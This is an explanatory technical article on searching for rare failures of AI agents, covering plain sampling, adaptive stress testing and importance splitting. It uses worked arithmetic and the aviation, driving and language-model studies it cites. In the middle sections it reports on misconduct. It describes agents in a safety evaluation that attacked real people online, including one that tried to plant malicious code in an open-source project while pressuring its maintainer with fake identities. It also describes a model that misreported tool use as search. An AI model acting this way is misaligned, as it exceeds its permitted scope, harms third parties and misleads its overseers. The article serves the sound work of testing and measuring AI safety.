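# Graded scores and rare yes-or-no failures as search signals in the stress testing of AI agents

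## Why rare yes-or-no failures are hard to search for

A stress test of an AI agent is a search for the conditions under which the agent fails. An agent is a language model or other AI system that uses tools to do things like read files, run commands or send messages, and sees the result of each action before it acts again. Many of the failures that worry testers most are yes-or-no events. For example, the agent either deleted the customer database or it didn't. If the agent deletes it once in ten thousand runs, a tester who just runs the agent repeatedly will get "no" almost every time, with no hint about where to look next.

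Testers therefore often guide the search with a score that should rise as a run gets closer to the failure. Adaptive stress testing uses such scores to look for the most likely path to a failure in a simulator. Importance splitting uses them to reach a rare failure through intermediate levels and estimate its probability. Testers of language-model agents increasingly use a second model, called a judge, to assign the score. Flaws in the score affect all of these methods.

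### Terms and a running example

The *target agent* is the AI system under test together with its tools and environment. A *trajectory* is one complete run of the target agent, consisting of the agent's outputs, its actions and what the environment returned. The *failure test* is the yes-or-no rule for whether a trajectory contains the failure, and it alone defines the failure. A *graded score* is a number that the tester assigns to a whole or partial trajectory, intended to be higher the closer the trajectory is to failure.

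Suppose an agent's job is to tidy a file store without deleting certain protected records. The agent fails if it deletes one, and the failure test checks the store's log for such a deletion. To fail, the agent has to take three steps in order. It opens the protected folder with probability 0.1. Once there, it drafts a delete command that covers the folder with probability 0.05, and then runs the command without asking the user with probability 0.02. The probability that a run includes all three steps is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

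Out of 10,000 typical runs, about 9,000 never open the folder. Another 950 open it but don't draft a command to delete the records, 49 draft the command but don't run it, and one deletes the records. The failure test returns the same result for all 9,999 runs that don't delete the records.

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a company that runs this agent 100,000 times a day would lose protected records about ten times a day. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can turn up repeatedly.

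### Where the chance comes from

A failure has a probability only relative to some distribution of runs. This *reference distribution* specifies which inputs the agent receives and how often, which disturbances occur in the environment, and how the agent's own randomness works. The *failure probability*, p, is the share of runs from this distribution that contain the failure.

Chance affects an agent's behavior in two ways. The instructions, files and tool errors vary from run to run, and the language model normally picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random from a weighted list, so the same instruction can lead to different actions. Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed and study only the model's sampling. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary only the prompts for ten open-weight models. They make each model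 always take its most probable next token, so the prompt determines the response. Their two commercial models ran with the providers' default sampling, so both the prompts and the sampling varied.

A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every instruction leads to the failure once in 10,000 tries. It could also mean that one instruction in 10,000 leads to it every time and the rest never do, in which case a search gains nothing by rerunning a harmless instruction. In the file-store example, the instruction and the files stay the same, and all the randomness comes from the agent's sampling.

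The choice of reference distribution can greatly change the estimated failure probability. Eshra and colleagues generated random prompts using the internal word representations of a surrogate model, and counted a response of 20,000 tokens or more as a failure. For one target model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated failure probability was 54.5% when the target served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues present these figures as controlled measures for comparing models, and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

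### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A tester may want to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate the failure probability.

To find a failure, a tester needs only one "yes" and may get it by any means, including inputs that no real user would send. An instruction to empty the protected folder and skip the confirmation might produce a deletion on the first try. That would show that nothing in the system blocks the command, but it would neither confirm nor refute the figure of 1 in 10,000. Yang and colleagues make this point about red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to expose its faults: an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure happens. Eshra and colleagues attribute this loss of information about frequency to the search itself, which moves the test away from the reference distribution and towards prompts that trigger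 failures.

The most likely failure is the failing trajectory with the highest probability under the reference distribution. Finding it helps an engineer decide what to repair, because a failure that needs five coincidences can usually wait. But its probability can be far lower than the total probability of failure. Suppose that total is 1 in 10,000, spread evenly over 1,000 trajectories. Each then has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and a tester who used one trajectory's probability as the total would underestimate the total by a factor of 1,000. This mistake is easy to make with language-model agents because they can do the same thing in so many wordings. Yang and colleagues count about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs for GPT-2 Small.

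An estimate of the failure probability may not identify the most likely failure. If a million runs of the file-store agent contained a hundred deletions, no two of them alike, the tester would know the failure rate fairly well but not which route deserves attention first. So a claim that a search method "works" means little unless it specifies which of the three aims the method works for.

### The arithmetic of plain sampling

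The obvious way to estimate p is to run N independent trials from the reference distribution, count the failures and divide by N. This is *plain sampling*, which statisticians call simple Monte Carlo. It needs no score and no knowledge of how the agent works, and its error is easy to calculate.

If each of N independent trials fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. The observed failure rate, used as an estimate of p, has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Its relative error is therefore √((1 − p)/(Np)), or about 1/√(Np) for small p, so it depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures. Eshra and colleagues accept the direct count if at least 20 of their first 200 prompts cause the failure, and otherwise use a more elaborate method. At exactly 20 failures, the relative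 error is about 0.21.

For the file-store agent, with p = 1 in 10,000, the numbers look like this:

| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | about 320% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

At ten minutes per run, a million runs take about 19 years of computing time. Spreading them over many machines shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost.

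A clean record is also weak evidence. After 1,000 runs without a deletion, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3 in 1,000, thirty times the true value.

Rare failures are harder to search for than to count. Suppose the tester rewords the instruction and triples the chance of a deletion to 3 in 10,000. A search should build on that change, but 1,000 runs with the new wording will still show no deletions 74% of the time. If the tester compares 1,000 runs of each wording, neither will show a deletion in about two comparisons out of three, leaving the tester unable to tell the improvement from a dead end or decide what to try next.

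### A failure common enough to count

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, encountered a very different case in July 2026, after setting agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project, using fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it.

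Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of about 8%. If the runs were independent trials from one distribution, the relative error of that estimate would be about 30%, small enough to tell 8% from 1%. If the failure had been as rare as the deletion in the file store, the chance of seeing it at least once in 122 runs would have been only about 1.2%.

The runs weren't independent trials from one distribution, though. One agent left messages, accounts and other material on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its intended scope. The 8% also averages over models that behaved differently. Two of the 19 catalogued actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs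 (21%), one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%), and none of the 44 runs with the remaining five models. Even 44 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of 6%.

AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. The evaluation found a failure by accident, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often the failure occurs. A later measurement shows how much the starting point matters. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The 83% is consistent with the 8% because the replays began partway through a run that had already moved some way towards the attack.

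### How far brute force reaches

Few organisations can run more trials than OpenAI, so its experience is a fair indication of the limits of plain sampling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company forecasts a model's misbehaviour before release. It takes recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and lets the new model write the next response. A language model then grades the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad responses is the forecast. This is plain sampling with a well-chosen reference distribution, in which chance comes from both the mix of real conversations and the new model's sampling.

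Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Their method can detect failures too rare for a small test to find. For GPT-5.4, the production rates included 110 cases of disallowed sexual content and 3.7 of disallowed self-harm content per 100,000 responses. The file-store failure, at 10 per 100,000, would fall between the two. However, a long agent run takes much more computation to produce than a chat response. Williams and colleagues also tried the method on about 120,000 trajectories of internal coding agents, with another model imitating the tools. In a sample of that size, a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 12 times, and one with a probability of 1 in a million would most likely not appear.

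OpenAI does not expect the method in its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. By the formula above, the simulation would miss the failure 90% of the time, the same as 1,000 runs in the file store.

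The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise a new type only if it appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and they wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new types, or 0.5% for each. To have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least 10 times, a type must be common enough to appear 20 times on average. In a sample of about 700,000 production responses, that is a rate of at least 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. This assumes that the audit never misses a type that appears at least 10 times.

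Sampling error is only part of the problem. The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the production rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences between the simulated and real environments, which more samples would not have corrected.

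One suggested remedy for rare failures is to skew the sample towards misbehaviour and then correct for the skew. This requires knowing which kinds of test make misbehaviour more likely, and results that are all "no" don't show that.

### Failures with a scale and failures without one

Some yes-or-no failures are defined by a threshold on a quantity that the tester can measure in every run. Eshra and colleagues, for example, study overlong responses, counting a response as a failure if it reaches 20,000 tokens. When they sampled prompts at random for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, half the responses were shorter than about 330 tokens and a quarter were longer than about 530. Both figures are far below the limit, but the tester can still use length as a graded score by looking at which prompts produced the longer responses and trying more like them.

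Deleting a protected record has no such scale. Yang and colleagues use almost the same case, an agent whose combination of tool calls deletes important data, to show what goes wrong when testers borrow the older methods unchanged. A tester can always turn the verdict into a score, with 1 for a deletion and 0 for everything else. But that score is 0 on all the runs a tester is likely to see, and it changes only when the search has already found a failure. To guide a search, a score has to be informative on partial trajectories and on complete ones that did not fail.

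Their answer is to separate defining the failure from guiding the search. The tester first bases the failure test on the harm they care about, then chooses a search signal. The signal need not define the failure and may instead track something that accompanies it or makes it possible. In the file store, a tester could count how many of the three steps the agent has taken. This would distinguish the 950 runs that opened the folder and the 49 that drafted the command from the 9,000 that did neither, though all of them would still get the same result on the failure test.

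## Adaptive stress testing: searching a simulator for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely path to a failure. Engineers developed it for aircraft and cars, which will almost always fail if their surroundings are hostile enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane too late for you to avoid a crash. Finding that crash teaches an engineer little, so the method looks for the failure that takes the least unusual series of events.

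### The simulator and the reward

The simulator contains the target system and its surroundings, and advances one time step at a time. At each step it takes a random input, called the *disturbance*, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading. In an ordinary simulation, the computer draws every disturbance from a probability model. In adaptive stress testing, a second program, the searcher, chooses the disturbances, and the tester uses the probability model only to work out how likely each choice was.

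The tester also chooses which simulator states count as failures (the failure set) and the step at which a run ends if it has reached none of them (the horizon). The failure set serves as the failure test, and the probability model serves as the reference distribution.

The aim is to make the product p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … as large as possible, where xₜ is the disturbance and sₜ the state at step t, on condition that the run ends in a failure. The searcher learns by reinforcement learning: it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards actions that bring a higher total. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give a general reward with three cases:

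- If the state is a failure, the reward is 0 and the run ends.
- If the run reaches the horizon without a failure, the reward is −α − βf(s). Here α is a large fixed penalty, f(s) is an optional graded term such as the distance by which the run missed a failure, and β is the weight of that term.
- At every other step, the reward is log p(x | s), the log-likelihood of the disturbance. The tester can subtract an optional hint, ηh(s), at each of these steps.

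A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so without the optional hint, the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. The formula printed in that paper has a minus sign in front of the log-likelihood term, which would reward the least likely disturbances. The formula in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) has the sign used here.

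### How large a penalty, and why a distance

Suppose the most likely failing path has a log-likelihood of −40 and an ordinary safe path has one of −5. With a penalty of 30, the safe path scores −35, which is higher than the failing path's −40, so a perfect searcher would learn to avoid failures. With a penalty of 100, the safe path scores −105 and the failing path scores higher. The break-even penalty is 35, the gap between the two log-likelihoods. A tester can't calculate that gap in advance, because the −40 is what the search is supposed to find. In practice, the tester can set the penalty far higher than any plausible gap.

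The derivation in Lee and colleagues obscures this point. Its last line replaces the sum of log-likelihoods with the product of the likelihoods and leaves the penalty unchanged, but the two expressions aren't equal. On the product scale, the failing path would score about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the safe one about 0.007, so a penalty of 1 would be more than enough. The searcher uses logarithms, so the penalty has to exceed 35.

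A high penalty for runs without a failure makes failure the best outcome, but it doesn't help the searcher find one. Until the first failure, every run gets the same penalty of 100, and rewards differ only in their log-likelihood term. The searcher therefore learns to choose ordinary disturbances. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so the log-likelihood term can lead the search away from failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer observe in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020).

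The graded term is meant to fix this. Suppose two aircraft pass 2,000 feet apart in one run, with a log-likelihood of −5, and 600 feet apart in another, with a log-likelihood of −15. With the fixed penalty alone, the runs score −105 and −115, so the wider pass scores higher. If the tester adds one point of penalty for every 100 feet of separation, the scores become −125 and −121, and the closer pass scores higher. Neither penalty applies to failing runs, so the best failure still scores −40, and the graded term guides the search without changing which failure is best.

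That holds only if a large fixed gap separates the scores of failures from those of near misses. Lee and colleagues use the miss distance as the entire penalty and add a bonus for failing. If the bonus is 0, a safe path with a log-likelihood of −5 and a miss distance of 20 scores −25, which is higher than the failure's −40. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that testers generally do set the bonus to 0, so whether a failure outscores a safe path depends on the units of the miss distance.

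### Searching over random seeds

Many simulators don't reveal their internal state. Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance software they tested as a compiled program that kept its own memory between calls, so the searcher could not read or set its state. They instead controlled the simulator's random number generator, which produces numbers that look random but are fully determined by a starting value, the *seed*. Setting the seed at each step therefore determines the disturbance at that step, and a list of seeds determines the whole run. To return to an earlier point, the searcher restarts the simulator and replays the list up to that point.

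The searcher explores these lists by *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and each branch adds one more seed to it. At every node it passes, the searcher either tries a new seed or follows the existing branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n),

where Q is the average reward that past runs collected from that branch onwards, N is the number of visits to the node and n the number of visits to the branch. The second term favours branches that the searcher has tried less often, and the constant c sets how strongly. When the searcher reaches a node that is new to the tree, it adds the node and completes the run with random seeds, which amounts to plain sampling from that point on. The result then updates the averages along the path. The best run may well come from the random part, so the searcher keeps a separate record of it.

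There are so many possible seeds that the search could try a new one every time and never learn anything about the old ones. To prevent this, the search adds a seed to a node only while the node has fewer than kNᵃ of them, where N is the number of visits to that node. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and a to 0.85, so 2,000 visits to the root allow about 320 different first seeds.

Seeds have no natural order, so finding that seed 41 produces a useful gust doesn't help the searcher predict what seed 42 will do, or work out that a slightly stronger gust would be better still. Deep reinforcement learning avoids this by replacing the tree with a neural network. The network takes in the current state, or the history of disturbances, and outputs a probability distribution over the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, training shifts the network towards disturbances that led to more reward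 than expected, and what it learns about one disturbance carries over to similar ones. This method requires a simulator that accepts disturbances directly.

Both kinds of searcher treat the target system as a black box. But Moss and colleagues note that something has to supply the probability of each disturbance, so the tester may need full access to the model of the environment.

### Near-collisions in the air

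Lee and colleagues mainly demonstrated the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that monitors nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The failure they searched for was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The graded term was the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

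Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model of US radar data and ran 2,000 iterations of tree search from each. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay of five seconds, or three for a follow-up instruction. Only the pilots' other manoeuvres were random. The search found a near-collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions. In a second test, three aircraft started on a circle and headed for its centre, and the search found a near-collision in 25 of 100 encounters within 1,000 iterations. Plain sampling, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found no near-collisions.

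This comparison doesn't show how much the distance term helped the search, because every search included it. Distance is also an imperfect measure of how close two aircraft are to this failure. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 510 feet apart are only 10 feet short of a near-collision, while two aircraft with one 150 feet directly above the other are 50 feet short. Under the distance term, the second pair still counts as much closer to failure.

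In one of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's response delay, so the pilot was below the other aircraft when he or she obeyed an instruction to climb. This path had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, a log-likelihood of about −40. A density is not a probability, and Lee and colleagues use it only as a relative measure of likelihood. In a three-aircraft case with a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, the system told all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and with three of them the pairwise messages can conflict. The developers already knew about this problem.

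"Most likely" means most likely under the disturbance model. In some of the failures, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these failures even rarer than the model implies, because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that pilots receive before any instruction. The search also holds each starting position fixed, so the likelihood of a path doesn't include how likely the aircraft were to start there.

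The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search found a near-collision, not the rate at which ACAS X fails. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%, roughly a thousandth of that share, in nearly six million simulated encounters based on the same radar model. For the 82 starting positions where the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues can't tell whether it missed one or none was possible.

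They also ran the search on two simulators at once, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, giving both the same seeds and rewarding the search when one system failed and the other did not. They kept the 10 best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. In 28 of those 27,000 runs, from 10 starting positions, ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, there were 39 such runs, from 22 starting positions. This agrees with earlier results from plain sampling, in which ACAS X was also safer. The counts depend on what the search happened to find, so they don't measure how much safer it is.

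### A car and a pedestrian

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk and compared tree search with a neural-network searcher. Each searcher controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the amount of noise in the car's sensors. A run without a collision received a penalty of 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The table gives the number of simulator steps and the reward of the collision path. A reward closer to 0 means the path counts as more likely under the reward function.

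| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Reward, tree search | Steps, neural network | Reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The neural network found better-scoring collisions than tree search in all three scenarios, but its advantage in speed is less clear. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% of the steps tree search did, which is true of the first and third scenarios, but in the second it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. In the second scenario, a single tree search took about 18,500 steps on average to find a collision, while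 the network took 800,000.

The path that the study's reward rates highest need not be the most likely one. The reward scores each disturbance as −log(1 + M), where M is its distance from the average in standard deviations, rather than by its log-likelihood. A hundred tiny disturbances with M = 0.1 therefore get a total penalty of about 9.5, while a single shock with M = 10 gets 2.4. Under the normal distribution that the study assumes, the log-likelihood falls by M²/2, so the penalties should be 0.5 and 50, which reverses the order. The reward also heavily penalizes tree search for leaving a little sensor noise in every step. With that noise set to zero, the tree-search paths score −71, −15 and −104, which is closer to the network's results but still worse.

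Only the second scenario revealed a defect in the car, whose driving model ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the kerb. In the first and third, a pedestrian walked into the car's path, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. The search still returned these collisions because the reward counted every collision as a failure. Koren and colleagues suggest restricting the failure set to collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame.

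### Searching without a hand-made distance

Cars and aircraft come with an obvious distance to failure. For systems without one, researchers have tried at least three substitutes.

Koren and Kochenderfer adapted *go-explore* for adaptive stress testing. The algorithm had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which players must complete several tasks before they earn any points. Go-explore keeps a pool of situations it has already reached. It picks one, returns to it by replaying the disturbances that led there, then applies random disturbances and adds any new situations to the pool. To avoid looking inside the simulator, Koren and Kochenderfer define a situation by the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. The algorithm picks a situation more often if it has rarely visited it or if runs from there have earned high rewards.

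The crosswalk test had three levels of difficulty. In the easy version, the pedestrian's average behaviour led to a collision and the reward included the distance to the car. The neural network, tree search and go-explore all found collisions, and the neural network found the most likely one. In the medium version, the pedestrian started further back and the reward had no distance term. Tree search and go-explore still found collisions, but the neural network found none in 100 iterations. The hard version was the same as the medium one except that it had 100 shorter steps instead of 50, and only go-explore found a collision.

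It is unclear whether the neural network failed for lack of the distance term, because the pedestrian's starting point also changed and the medium version was never run with the distance switched on. The experiment does show that go-explore can find failures without a distance in a case where the other two methods can't. Instead of the score, go-explore needs the ability to return exactly to an earlier point. For language-model agents, that means saving the transcript and the state of the tools, as Anthropic must have done in some form to replay the GitHub incident from the middle.

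The *backward algorithm* needs a known failure. The searcher starts its training runs a few steps before the end of a failing path, where it is easy to find a failure again. Once it finds one, it starts a little earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the beginning. Because it can leave the known path, it can find a more likely failure. Koren and Kochenderfer applied the algorithm to the failures from all three of their methods, and it improved every one.

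Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer used the backward algorithm to carry failures over from a fast simulator to a slow one. In four comparisons with a neural network that searched the slow simulator directly, the algorithm needed between 4.7% and 44% as many steps in that simulator. The largest reduction, from 135,000 steps to 6,330, came when the two simulators differed most, in how the car perceived its surroundings. Reusing the network trained in the fast simulator reduced the number of slow steps further in the three cases where that was possible, but in other trials it prevented the search from finding any failure. Counting steps in both simulators, the method took more steps than direct search in three of the four comparisons, so it saves time only if the fast simulator is fast enough to make up for the extra steps. It also can't be relied on to find failures that have no counterpart in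 the fast simulator.

Human judgement is a third substitute. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a self-driving policy on a simulated highway, where the searcher chose among five actions for each of the eight nearest cars. They had no good probability model for such combinations of actions, so they asked people to label individual moments as dangerous or safe, trained a classifier on the labels, and rewarded the searcher at each step for situations the classifier rated dangerous. Where the classifier's confidence was low, they used a hand-made measure based on the distance to the car ahead.

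In one of two starting set-ups, the median share of moments in a failing run that broke a formal driving-safety rule was 32% when the search used the danger rating, up from 21% when it used the distance alone. The failures were still real collisions in the simulator. However, because the danger rating had replaced the likelihood term, the search looked for collisions that followed a lot of dangerous driving rather than for the most likely collision.

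Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried replacing the labels with the driving policy's own estimates of how much its choice of action mattered. This helped only slightly. The choice matters a great deal when a car is boxed in at a safe distance, even though nothing is wrong, and hardly at all when a crash is already unavoidable.

### Language models as the target

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models that drive a simulated car. At each moment the model receives a description of the traffic and chooses to accelerate, slow down, change lanes or carry on. The searcher holds one moment fixed and changes the prompt. It can specify a cautious or aggressive style, remove the examples, shuffle the details, add noise, or leave out any of four kinds of sensor data. These changes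 allow 240 prompts for each moment. The searcher samples five decisions per prompt, and its reward is the increase in a measure of undesirable behaviour.

Two of the three measures record how much the five decisions disagree. Disagreement is a loose proxy for failure, because a model may alternate between two safe actions or choose a fatal one all five times. The third measure is the negative of the average reward that the driving simulator gives for the five decisions. It is closer to measuring failure because collisions lower the reward, but driving slowly also lowers it. Prompts chosen with this measure made one of the models crash in new drives, though not consistently.

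None of the three includes a likelihood term. Removing all but one of the sensors counts the same no matter how rarely sensors fail, so the search looks for any bad prompt rather than the most likely one. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for removing sensors that rarely fail, which would partly restore the original aim of finding the most likely failure.

The results also don't show whether the tree search helped. For three small open models and 20 traffic situations each, a search of about 60 prompts found that 43% to 47% produced more than two different decisions, depending on the settings. Searches of the entire space found 45% to 46%. Chakraborty and colleagues take this to mean that a partial search represents the whole space well at a quarter of the size. But 60 prompts picked at random would be expected to give the same share, and a search that concentrated on bad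 prompts should have given a higher one.

Keeping the likelihood term is harder for text than for wind or sensor noise, because a tester who can see only a model's outputs does not know the probability of a particular reply. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a related method by Hardy and others that trains a second language model to write prompts that elicit toxic replies. This method needs access to token probabilities.

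### What the most likely path leaves out

Even a perfect search returns a path to failure, not the total probability of failure. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer say that estimating this probability isn't the goal of the method, and warn that starting from failures in a simulator that takes little compute could lead to a serious underestimate of it.

A path's probability equals the total probability of failure only if no other path fails. That would be true of the file store if its three steps were the only random events, but a real language model can word the same run in many ways, and each wording is a separate path.

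Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argue that the most likely failure at least gives an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound applies to each failure path separately, not to their combined probability. It also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they acknowledge that the method can stop at a local maximum.

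## Importance splitting: reaching a rare failure through intermediate levels

Unlike adaptive stress testing, importance splitting estimates the total probability of failure. The tester divides the path to a rare failure into stages, estimates the chance of getting from each stage to the next, and multiplies those chances. At each stage the tester copies the runs that got that far and drops the others, so most of the computing time goes to runs that have already moved towards the failure.

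*Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (Cérou and Guyader, 2007) traces importance splitting to Kahn and Harris, who used it in 1951 to study particle transmission. Later researchers applied it to queues and telecommunication networks.

The other classic remedy is importance sampling, which draws trials from a changed distribution that fails more often and then reweights them. Cérou and Guyader consider splitting much simpler to apply, because a good changed distribution is hard to find for a complex system. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) warns that a common way of choosing the distribution can do worse than plain sampling when the failure has two or more most likely forms. A tester who uses the single path from an adaptive stress test to estimate a probability runs this risk.

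### A small probability as a product of larger ones

In the file-store example, let A₁ be the event that a run opens the protected folder, A₂ the event that it also drafts the delete command, and A₃ the event that it also runs the command. These events are nested: every run in A₃ is in A₂, and every run in A₂ is in A₁. The conditional probability P(A₂ | A₁) is therefore just P(A₂)/P(A₁), and likewise for the next stage. Multiplying gives

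P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₂) = P(A₁) × P(A₂)/P(A₁) × P(A₃)/P(A₂) = P(A₃).

Everything except the failure probability cancels. With a graded score, the tester chooses rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on. The nested events are then "the score reaches L₁", "the score reaches L₂", and so on up to the failure itself.

The identity is exact for any nested events, whether or not the stages are independent. It also holds when the score is poor, but one factor is then almost as small as the failure probability, so the tester still has to estimate the probability of a rare event.

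### The file store with 1,000 runs per stage

The simplest version fixes the levels in advance. The tester starts 1,000 runs of the file-store agent and stops each one when it opens the folder or finishes without doing so. About 100 open the folder, and the tester saves the complete state of each. The tester then starts ten new runs from each saved state, with fresh randomness, and about 50 of these 1,000 runs draft the command. The tester saves the states of those 50 and starts 20 new runs from each. About 20 of these 1,000 runs delete the records. The estimated probability of deletion is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001.

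Each stage is plain sampling on a small scale, so the estimated chance q of passing it in n runs has a relative variance (the relative error squared) of (1 − q)/(nq). For a product of independent estimates, the relative variances approximately add up:

| Stage | Runs | Expected successes | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the folder | 1,000 | 100 | 9/1,000 |
| Draft the command | 1,000 | 50 | 19/1,000 |
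| Run the command | 1,000 | 20 | 49/1,000 |
| Whole estimate | 3,000 | | 77/1,000 |

The square root of 0.077 is about 0.28, so the estimate has a relative standard deviation of 28%. Plain sampling with 3,000 runs has a relative variance of about 3.3 and a relative standard deviation of 183%, and would produce no deletions 74% of the time. It would need about 130,000 runs to reach 28%. Splitting reduces the work by more than the ratio of run counts, because two thirds of its runs start partway through the task.

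This calculation assumes that a run's chance of reaching the next stage depends only on the stage it has reached, which is unlikely to be true of real agents. Of two runs that have opened the folder, one may have a plan to free up disk space in its transcript and the other a note that the records are protected. Suppose that only one in ten of the runs that open the folder can go on to draft the command, and that those do so half the time. The average is still 5%, but now only about 10 of the 100 saved runs, give or take 3, can draft the command, and the second-stage result varies with that number. This raises the relative standard deviation of the whole estimate from 28% to about 40%.

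The estimate remains correct on average, but a tester who put the three success counts into the formula would still report an error of 28%. Repeating the entire procedure several times and comparing the results gives a more reliable estimate of the error. A better score would also help, and the best possible score is the chance of failure from the current point, because it puts runs that are equally likely to fail on the same level. A score that ignores the main route to the failure can cause the estimate to miss most of the failure probability.

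### How many levels and how many copies

More levels make each step easier but leave fewer runs for each level. The following table shows this trade-off for 3,000 total runs and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, if all stages are equally likely, all runs use the same resources and the assumption above holds.

| Stages | Chance of passing each | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.0001 | 183% |
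| 2 | 0.01 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.046 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 22% |
| 6 | 0.22 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.46 | 24% |

The first intermediate level provides most of the benefit, and the exact number of levels hardly matters after that. Uneven stages are only slightly worse, with the file store's three stages giving 28% instead of the 25% that even stages would give.

In the older form of the method, the tester makes a fixed number of copies, R, of every run that reaches a level, so the total number of runs can grow or shrink. Cérou and Guyader credit Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999), in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, with showing that for very rare events it is best to give every stage the same chance q of being passed and to set R = 1/q, which keeps the number of runs about constant. After ten levels, half as many copies would shrink 1,000 runs to about one, while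 twice as many would multiply the runs by about a thousand, and most of the new ones would be near-duplicates.

### Letting the scores set the levels

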